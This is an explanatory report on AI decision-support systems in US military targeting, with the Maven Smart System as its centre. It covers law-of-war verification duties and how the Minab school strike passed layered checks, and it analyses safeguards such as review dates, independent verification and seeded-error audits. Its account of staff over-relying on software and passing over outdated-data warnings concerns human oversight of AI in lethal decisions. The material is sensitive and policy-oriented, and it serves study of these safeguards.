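# Pauses, layered checks and adversarial audits for AI-supported military targeting

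## How does a target reach a strike list, and where does AI enter?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order, and with what weapon or other means. In a large air campaign, analysts, lawyers and officers share this work, and the United States has been bringing artificial intelligence into it since 2017. An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides on the attack. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it.

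Decision-support software can propose targets faster than staff can examine them, so a wrong entry, such as a clinic recorded as a barracks, may pass through much of the process before anyone looks at it closely. Compulsory pauses, independent checks, and audits by people who try to prove entries wrong might stop it. How much these safeguards could add depends on the checks that already exist. The United States has published a good deal about its existing checks.

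### The path of one building

A storehouse at the edge of an army barracks, to use an imaginary example, enters the process as a database record. For decades the main database has been the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), where US intelligence agencies keep what they know about foreign military facilities, units and equipment. The storehouse's record holds a name, an identifying number, coordinates and a code for its function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the instruction for this work, allows only the organisation responsible for an official record to change it, though later editions may differ in detail. An analyst elsewhere who notices a mistake files a change request, which the responsible organisation reviews.

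The Defense Intelligence Agency has been building the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to succeed MIDB. Copying a record into MARS doesn't by itself update it, so if nobody has looked at a storehouse for ten years, the information in its record will still be ten years old.

In target development, analysts turn the record into a target folder. They write down what the storehouse does for the enemy, why striking it would matter, which parts are critical and what civilian objects stand nearby, and they cite their sources. Someone in the command then reviews the nomination independently. If it passes, the storehouse becomes a candidate target.

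Intelligence staff then vet the target, which means checking that the information about it is accurate. The command sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepted communications). Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, non-concur or abstain. The agencies normally have ten working days, or 48 hours if the command requests and justifies expedited vetting. Because the agencies' capacity is limited, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask commands to send only about 20 candidates per session and to justify any larger batch.

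An agency abstains when it has no expertise or no intelligence of its own on the target, so even if four agencies take part in vetting the storehouse, only one may know anything about it. The Joint Chiefs also allow commanders to skip vetting altogether, though they advise against it and warn that it may significantly increase the commander's operational risk.

In validation, the command checks that a target serves the operation and may lawfully be attacked. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander or a delegated general or admiral decides. This happens once when the storehouse goes on the list for planning and again when it goes on the shorter, prioritised list for actual attack. Vetters establish whether the building is an enemy storehouse, without considering any concerns about striking it. Validators do not repeat that work and ask only whether the command may and should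 strike an enemy storehouse. A lawyer who applies the law correctly to a wrong description will therefore still approve a wrong target.

Staff must also compare the target with the no-strike list, the record of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that must not be attacked. A separate instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), covers how commands nominate, verify and circulate entries and change their status. A place can gain or lose protection. A hospital, for example, may lose it if the enemy uses the building as a barracks. The comparison works only for places that someone has entered on the list. Suppose the army gave up the storehouse last spring and a charity opened a clinic there. If no one reported the change, the target record will be wrong and, for the same reason, the clinic will be missing from the no-strike list.

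The estimate of civilian harm has a similar limit because it deals chiefly with what stands near the target. Staff work out which civilian objects fall within the radius of the weapon's effects and record the distance and direction to the nearest one. If the target folder mistakes a medical facility for a military site, staff can assess the nearby houses carefully and still miss the patients inside the target.

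A board then merges and ranks the nominations from different parts of the force, and the commander or a delegate approves the prioritised list. Aircrews or missile units plan and carry out the strike. In the assessment that follows, staff estimate the physical damage, judge whether the target can still perform its function and recommend whether to strike again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want harm to civilians assessed, but noted in 2016 that the existing assessment literature did not yet include this.

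Months or years can pass between the first of these steps and the last, so each command limits how old the intelligence behind a target may be. An entry that passes the limit comes off the list and should be vetted and validated again before it returns. This is a real safeguard, but every command chooses its own limit, and some of the other review intervals are long. Target lists for existing plans are reviewed at least every three years, and the images and diagrams in a target folder every five years. In a crisis, staff should recheck the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin. Otherwise, they vet a target again only after observing a significant change in what it does, which requires someone to be monitoring it.

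### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which staff develop targets ahead of time and either schedule action against them or hold a plan ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are already on a list but were not selected for that day. Others, such as an unexpected missile launcher, are new, and the whole sequence from description to approval has to fit into the time available.

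The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, applies the same general standards of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targets. However, staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike, and may treat it as fully developed once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. This is sensible when the target is a missile about to launch, but it means that people under time pressure must decide how much intelligence is enough.

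### What Maven does and what it leaves to people

The main US decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative. The data company Palantir is its lead software integrator. The Washington think tank CSIS published the fullest public description of the system, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, in 2026.

Maven is used before anyone nominates a target. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around objects of interest, and analysts accept or reject the labels. The analysts' map combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which staff used to consult on separate systems. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on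 Maven CSIS cites.

During planning, users can ask a large language model questions, use it to look for patterns across thousands of detections and have it suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude had powered these functions up to the time CSIS wrote. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, sends the order from the same screen and watches the result through sensor feeds. Maven can also store damage assessments.

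People still confirm the labels, choose among the targets and pass each request up the chain of command for approval. Public accounts give much less detail on how Maven affects vetting or the comparison with the no-strike list. Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities, which CSIS reproduces and describes as non-exhaustive, includes target management and AI-supported planning but no test of whether a stored record is still true. The gap matters because confirming a label is a different job from vetting a target. An analyst can correctly confirm that the yellow box contains a storehouse-shaped building with trucks outside, but the picture may not show who uses the building now.

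Israel's military has used two AI systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers reported that human review of Lavender's output could be very brief. The Israeli military disputes this account.

### How much faster

The best-known figure on speed comes from exercises, in which units practise on simulated and dummy targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed people who built and used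 the system and watched one exercise. The comparison covers efficiency and includes no figure for wrong targets for either group.

Probasco also reported that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The leaders did not tie their goal to a cell of that size, but the example shows how short each decision could become.

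US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a press briefing on 2 March (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). CSIS says that Maven helped with these strikes and that the number was ten times what had been possible before Maven, but it doesn't show how it calculated the multiple. By 28 March the total had passed 11,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of about 380 a day.

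Caine told the same briefing that the operation was the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against this set of targets, so his number doesn't mean that software found 1,000 targets in a day. At 20 candidates a session, vetting 1,000 targets takes 50 sessions, which a staff with years to prepare can hold. The danger is that information on such a list may be out of date. Every target needs to be rechecked at about the same time, just before the war starts, when the staff is busiest.

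The software may have sped up dynamic targeting most. Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, a former head of CENTCOM, said in April 2026 that the command had built a system able to handle more than 1,000 dynamic targets every 24 hours. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said in remarks published by DefenseScoop that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds. Both men ran the system they were praising, and neither statement includes an error rate. CSIS also gives no error rate to support its judgement that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour.

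### What a final approval shows

Officials respond to worries about this pace by pointing to human decision-makers. Cooper said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the commanders above them, not the software, are accountable for whether an AI tool is used lawfully.

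A commander's approval authorizes a strike but doesn't establish that the target is what the folder describes, and the commander rarely has the evidence at hand to check. A commander who approves a list of several hundred targets sees summaries. Each summary rests on an analyst's description, some votes (perhaps mostly abstentions) and a legal opinion that takes the description as given. The commander's signature doesn't show whether those people each checked the building afresh or all relied on the same old record. Lyngaas wrote that bad information had probably reached the commander who approved the US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

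The software can make this worse even when people still make every decision. A clean display with a ranked recommendation makes it easy to agree, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, is a familiar problem in other fields. To confirm that someone checked the storehouse, an outsider would want to know who looked at it, when, with what source, and whether that person could have stopped the strike. It would also help to know how often people in that role reject a strike.

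### The three safeguards

An institutional pause is a delay or stop imposed by a rule, so it does not depend on one person choosing to hesitate. The rule can set a review date, after which staff may not use a target entry until someone has checked it again. The storehouse's entry might lock after 90 days, whether or not anybody had doubts about it. A waiver is a named officer's permission to proceed when a required check has not been met. It keeps the rule workable in an emergency and records who gave permission.

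A verification layer is a separate check that can stop a wrong target from going forward. Extra layers help to the extent that they are independent, meaning they do not share data, methods, incentives or superiors, so one can catch what another misses. Layers that are not independent can all fail at once for the same reason, which is called common-cause failure. If the vetters, the keepers of the no-strike list and Maven's users all rely on the same outdated record, they will all miss the clinic in the old storehouse.

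In an adversarial audit, people examine a target list and try to prove its entries wrong. For the storehouse, auditors would look for signs of the clinic in recent images, public maps and the charity's own website. To test the reviewers, the organisers can add known false entries, called seeded errors, to a test list and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the command has a first estimate that its checks miss 40% of false entries.

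## What checks does the law of war already require before an attack?

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The imaginary storehouse beside the barracks qualifies while the army keeps supplies in it, but no longer qualifies once a charity runs a clinic there instead.

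Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters gave those who launch an attack duties of their own because earlier observations might prove partly wrong and the situation might have changed since the planning. However, the duty to stop begins only when a mistake becomes apparent, and it doesn't oblige anyone to halt at a set time and look for one. If the charity's letter about its clinic never gets beyond a liaison office, the crew who could call off the strike will have no reason to do so.

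Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Both rules apply only when someone has a doubt, and a record that lists a building as an army storehouse without qualification may not raise any.

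Several states, including the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey, have not joined the Protocol. Customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as legally binding, still applies to them. The study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty to verify as Rule 16 and the duty to cancel or suspend as Rule 19. Rule 19 is slightly weaker than the treaty because it requires parties only to do "everything feasible" to stop the attack. It is more disputed whether the presumptions are part of customary law. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that they were, but since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

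### What verifying a target involves

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Staff gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the target they are about to hit is the one they assessed. For the storehouse, they might collect images and reports, ask how old these are and whether they all trace back to one source, apply the legal definition, and match the building in the sensor feed to the one in the folder.

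NATO calls the final match positive identification, and the standard in its doctrine is reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective. But Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, points out that a single intelligence source may sometimes meet the formal requirements for positive identification without showing that the target is lawful.

The duty applies to each person or object, so it isn't enough to establish that army storehouses in general are lawful targets. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that before the army attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities, it needs thoroughly verified information about that individual's identity and activity. By that standard, the army could use a list produced by Lavender, Israel's system for marking suspected fighters, to decide whom to investigate, but it would still have to investigate each person before attacking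 them.

Verification also has to stay current. The British military manual requires commanders to review target lists constantly, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a target's inclusion on an approved list does not by itself establish that it is a military objective. Sari concludes that a legal finding made at validation, the command's own check, doesn't satisfy the duty to verify unless sufficiently current intelligence supports it when the commander decides to attack. This is the closest the law comes to setting a review date, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

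Even so, the duty requires effort, not a particular outcome. One ICRC draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives. Britain objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on requiring attackers to do what was feasible. A strike on a clinic therefore doesn't by itself prove a breach of the duty to verify, and any legal finding on the school in Minab would have to consider what the attackers could have checked.

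### How much certainty is enough?

States differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only when doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. The ICRC's commentary asks attackers to seek more information even when doubt is slight, but many military lawyers reject this because wartime intelligence is rarely complete.

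These differences matter more as lists grow. If each of 1,000 entries has a 95% chance of being correct, about 50 will be wrong, even though each looks well supported. At 60%, every entry would still pass a more-likely-than-not test, but about 400 would be wrong.

Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misguided, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on both the military advantage and the risk from a mistaken identification. An isolated radar tracking aircraft and a building on a busy street shouldn't have to meet the same threshold. Software makes it easy for staff to turn a confidence score into a fixed cut-off, but a score of 0.94 for "storehouse" may measure only how closely the roof and loading doors resemble those in the training images, not the chance that the army still uses the building.

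Casualty estimates can mislead in a similar way. The proportionality rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. As Sari notes, it applies to attacks on military objectives, so the attacker must first verify that the target is one. A commander who approves 200 strikes because each falls below a casualty limit may not have checked that all 200 targets are military. Staying below the limit doesn't show that a strike is proportionate either, because whether harm is excessive must be judged for each attack in its circumstances.

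### Does a fast tempo reduce what is feasible?

Many states define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The definition leaves open whether those circumstances include a timetable the commander chose.

There is a serious case for considering the timetable when deciding which checks the law requires. Speed can save lives, because an air force that destroys launchers and command posts within hours gives the enemy less time to fire back or move weapons into towns. A slower campaign may kill more people on both sides. Reconnaissance aircraft and analysts are also scarce. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider whether these resources are available, how complete and reliable their information is, and what risk their forces would run to get more.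 If the law required every check that an unhurried staff could make, it would come close to the absolute duty that the negotiators rejected. A fast process may also include more checks than a slow one. The Gospel, Israel's system for proposing structures as targets, reportedly compares telephone, imagery and location data before it generates an alert.

The opposing argument is that a commander could otherwise weaken the duty to do "everything feasible" by hurrying, for example by scheduling 1,000 strikes for one day and then pleading that the day was too short. The duty also covers preparation. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use available technical means to identify targets during operations. A state that can pay for software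 to propose targets faster can presumably pay for some extra capacity to check them. Assaad and Dorsey's *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) warns that using AI systems to speed up targeting encourages reliance on unverified outputs. It calls for safeguards that preserve people's authority to question or override a recommendation, particularly when time is short.

A staff might be able to recheck only 400 of its 1,000 planned targets before the first day of a war. If the chosen tempo fully counts as a limit on how much checking is feasible, the commander may strike the other 600 on older information, as long as there is a good military reason to hit them all that day. If the tempo must allow time to verify, the command has to delay those 600 strikes or find more analysts before the war begins.

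The case for another check before an attack depends largely on why the target cannot wait. When a missile is about to launch, the enemy determines how much time there is, and surprise may justify hitting many air-defence sites at once. It is harder to see why a storehouse that has been in the database for ten years must be hit in the first hour if a fresh check would take until the afternoon. The case for another check therefore seems stronger for fixed targets on long-prepared lists, unless the commander can give a reason for haste that applies to the target itself. However, neither the treaty nor the usual definition of "feasible" states this rule, and a commander could reasonably argue that the value of a first-day attack lies in hitting everything together.

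### Why a weapons review can miss the problem

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Assaad and Dorsey say this duty is arguably customary, which would make it binding on states outside the treaty, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree.

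It is also unclear how far the duty applies to decision-support software. Sari doesn't consider such software a weapon, because it informs a human decision and has no physical effect itself. Assaad and Dorsey treat it as part of the weapon systems that states should review, and note that "means and methods" covers more than weapons.

Even a full review might not prevent wrong strikes. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass one, and that the problem is mainly how forces use them. For example, reviewers might examine a system with trained analysts who spend an hour on each proposal, and properly conclude that a force could use it lawfully. A unit could later give those analysts 500 proposals a day and 30 seconds for each. The software would be the same, but the analysts could barely verify its output. Reviewers could address this by approving the system only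 for a stated workload and a minimum check of each proposal, if commanders had to keep to those conditions.

A system's purpose can also change. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change should trigger a new review, and that software which keeps learning or receiving updates may need repeated reviews.

Recent US policy favours quicker legal reviews of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that sets a ten-day target for reviews of counter-drone weapons, counted from when reviewers have the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review. The memorandum doesn't cover targeting software in general, but it shows that the amount of review can depend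 on whether officials classify a system as a weapon.

### What US Directive 3000.09 covers

The same distinction limits the main US policy on autonomy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

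Software that proposes the storehouse to an analyst does neither. The directive may cover the guided missile that later hits the building, but it isn't a check on the record that led the operator to choose that building. Most decision-support systems fall outside the directive for this reason, even where the human decision is brief. Sari sees a similar danger in definitions under discussion at the United Nations, since a system could fall outside the category of autonomous weapons even if a person only approves its proposals without scrutiny.

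Officials sometimes overstate what the directive guarantees. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. That claim appears to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*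 proposes extending the directive to the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, by treating it as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, systems like Maven could come under the directive's rules.

### Which of the three safeguards does the law require?

The law requires a stop only when it becomes apparent that a target is not lawful. It does not require an institutional pause that takes effect whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The duty to keep verification current supports setting review dates, because a fixed date is a practical way to make staff recheck targets. But a target-list entry could go out of date the day after its review, so meeting the date would not always satisfy the law.

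Military manuals also support independent layers of verification. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other, and the US manual lists a review of accuracy and reliability first among its feasible precautions. Article 57 doesn't specify how many people must check a target or whether they may all use the same database.

A force could be obliged to use an adversarial audit even though the Protocol does not mention such audits. If it had a trained team available to test a list of fixed targets overnight, and no military reason to attack before morning, it would struggle to explain why the audit was not feasible.

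## How did a school pass through the checks on a US target list?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during morning classes. The building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and US intelligence still listed it that way. Several American checks could have caught the mistake, and two reportedly produced some kind of warning. An analyst noticed that the site had changed, and the target databases flagged old records, but the strike went ahead.

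Most public information about these checks comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. A US official with knowledge of that investigation spoke to the Associated Press (2026). CNN's July report drew on three sources familiar with the decisions, and was summarised by Straight Arrow News and Aydogan (2026), of the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The accounts largely agree, but the same people may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

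### What hit the school, and how many people died

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but in March its own preliminary inquiry reportedly found that US forces had hit the school through a "targeting error" (Turse, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), munitions experts also judged that images of the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

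Sources disagree about the number of missiles. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described two, which struck the building and its grounds. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that survivors also told United Nations investigators the school was struck twice. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound. NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026) reports that an Iranian embassy alleged three launches, while a representative of the Supreme Leader spoke of two attacks. The Associated Press could not verify any figure. The sources may disagree partly because some count only direct hits while others include missiles that landed nearby.

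The number of strikes matters because a later one might have been called off. Just Security reports that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the second missile hit that room. It asks whether anyone on the American side looked at the result of the first strike before releasing the next missile. The duty to call off an attack once a mistake becomes apparent could have helped only if someone was watching and had time to act. The Pentagon has not disclosed the time between the launches.

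The most firmly established count of the dead comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. The Associated Press reports that Airwars identified 157 people by name. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives the same numbers from a Drop Site News investigation. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, but summaries of its reports differ on whether that figure covers everyone or only the children, with 14 teachers counted separately. Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign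 journalists out, which made every early count hard to check.

### An old record of a changed building

The mistake began with the target record. According to New York Times reporting cited by Human Rights Watch, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at CENTCOM created the strike coordinates from that outdated information.

Anyone who compared the record with recent images could have seen a problem. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the building and the base inside one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, Straight Arrow News reports. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The watchtowers had gone, and the school had been visible online for years. No evidence has emerged that the military was using the building, though an analyst might still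 have hesitated to call it civilian because it stood within the same outer walls as the base and some of its pupils were officers' children.

The rules already required a review of the images in a target folder every five years, which should have guarded against this kind of decay. If that interval still applied and the building had its own folder, at least one review should have taken place between the end of construction, around 2017, and the war. It is not publicly known whether staff skipped that review or carried it out and missed the change. Skipping it would be a failure to follow the rule, but missing the change would be more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on review dates, because it would mean that someone had renewed the entry without really examining it.

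### The note that stayed in another system

The Los Angeles Times reports that in 2019 an analyst logged remarks about changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. The difference matters because a remark about new walls should prompt another look, whereas a record that the building is a school should take it off the target list immediately.

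In either case, the failure came after the analyst's discovery. The official told the Associated Press that the discovery was not made sufficiently known across military and intelligence staffs, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. No public account establishes whether the analyst also filed a change request, the usual way to get a record corrected. An extra analyst looking at the same pictures might have reached the same conclusion and recorded it in the same place. The process lacked a way for a doubt recorded in one system to block the target in another.

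The no-strike list should have provided a second chance to identify the school. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office and is one of the few people to discuss these checks under his own name, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. He said that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped his office's work on updating it. Bryant was describing the list in general, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether it included the school. But if the target developers did not know about the school, either the list lacked it or the comparison with the list failed.

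### The warnings about old data

CNN reported on a later check, which seems to have partly worked. Both MIDB and its successor MARS carried warnings that some records on Iranian targets were outdated and needed review. CNN's three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as the military hurried to build its target lists, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. One source told CNN, in a remark Aydogan quotes, "It was obviously old info." US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

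If this account is right, the United States already had something close to a review date, but it was not binding. Under the standards, an entry comes off the list once its intelligence is too old, but the school's entry stayed on with a warning that a commander in a hurry could pass over. There is also no public sign that a named officer had to sign a waiver for the school or give a reason for using the old record.

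A commander might understandably pass over such a warning, because it concerned the age of the information rather than a suspected error. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was reportedly more than ten years old, and most old records of barracks and harbours are probably still right. If hundreds of entries carried the same flag, it did not help distinguish a school from a real barracks, and dropping all those entries would have made the first day of attacks much smaller.

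But on a long list, even a small share of wrong entries means several wrong strikes, and nobody can say in advance which ones. The flag gave commanders a reason to review the old entries before striking. That review would have been slow but possible for buildings that appear in commercial satellite images.

It is unclear whether the warnings concerned the school specifically. Straight Arrow News reports that commanders disregarded warnings about the school site itself, but it also describes the warnings more loosely, as flags on some Iranian records. The commanders' responsibility depends considerably on whether the school's own record was flagged.

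### Which records staff refreshed first

Staff updated some records before the war but could not get through them all. They began with mobile targets and those that posed a greater threat, so fixed sites such as the one in Minab remained largely unverified, according to Aydogan's summary of CNN's report.

This order makes sense if the aim is to make the attack work and protect American crews. A missile launcher can move within an hour and an air-defence battery can shoot down an aircraft, while a naval base will be in the same place next week. But a fixed building can change its use, and the longer nobody has looked at it, the greater the risk that civilians have moved in. The staff's order therefore left the oldest records unchecked, even though fixed buildings are the easiest targets to recheck because an analyst knows exactly where to look.

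The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times blamed the timetable, saying the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault in the final days of February left less time to finalise targets. This seems at odds with General Caine's statement that the operation followed months and in some cases years of planning. Both could be true if the military had collected the targets over years but chose and rechecked the first day's list only at the end. In that case, the records would have had more time to go out of date, and staff would have had only days to find the outdated ones.

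A second explanation for why the building was on the first day's list comes from UN investigators, who reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Because the commander could leave, this would give the attackers a better reason for haste than the destruction of a fixed building. A new report about the commander could also have made an old record look current by seeming to confirm that the site was still military. The officials in the Los Angeles Times' account gave a broader reason, which was that the Guard's naval division was high on CENTCOM's list. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, or whether both played a part.

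### The reviews that came last

The lawyers and the planners who estimate civilian harm both take the description of a target as given, so neither group was likely to catch this mistake. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the old DIA label would not have exposed it. A planner who believed the building was military and empty of civilians could have expected few civilian deaths.

A review by civilian-harm specialists might have identified the school, because they start with the people in the area rather than the enemy's facilities. They map a target's civilian surroundings, assess whether civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site because the Pentagon had cut most of the staff, including nine of CENTCOM's ten, and planners had decided not to involve the group.

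The review had become routine in recent years, but planners were not required to include it. It is also unclear whether the review would have saved the school. Specialists would probably have found the school if they had opened a current map or searched for it online, but they might have repeated the mistake if they had relied on the outdated no-strike list.

### The dispute about Maven

The Minab record went into Maven, Palantir's targeting software, along with other possible targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the internal review told the Los Angeles Times that staff used Maven to do much of the work of preparing target lists in several minutes, when it had taken hours in past conflicts. They also said some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the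 intelligence. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from.

A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for data quality or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the contract's terms. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that the earlier version had a weaker check or none, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised such a check.

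The two sides may not contradict each other. Maven may have worked as the contract required while its users believed that it did more. Staff who think the software checks for old data have less reason to check for it themselves, so nobody may end up checking. Just Security similarly warns that software may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence" without having created the error. Earlier in the year, officials had said the mistake was unlikely to have originated in an AI system, which is compatible with the later claim that people trusted the system too much.

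NDTV reports that a former CIA director told its conference he believed a human made the decision with help from AI. His account would rule out a machine choosing the school and firing on its own, but few of the detailed accounts ever claimed that. It matters more whether Maven's users could see the warnings in the databases. If they could, the main failure was the commanders' decision to proceed, and a rule that locked old entries might have prevented the strike. If the warnings did not appear in Maven, staff may have taken their absence to mean that the record was sound, and the remedy would have to start with the connection between the databases and Maven.

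### Was it a war crime?

In September 2026 a fact-finding mission of three independent experts, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor the attack on the neighbouring base explained the damage. They found that US forces aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, despite knowing of a substantial risk that it was civilian. This doesn't mean the experts thought the United States set out to kill schoolchildren.

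The experts considered this worse than negligence. They wrote that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report*, 2026). Their report isn't legally binding, and they had to rely partly on press accounts of the American inquiry.

Just Security had earlier taken a more cautious view, based on the preliminary US findings. It agreed that attacking a fixed site on years-old intelligence was hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. But it argued that a war crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and that even gross negligence is not enough. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, counts serious violations committed recklessly as war crimes. The warnings in the databases are central to this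 disagreement because it is largely about how much a person must have known.

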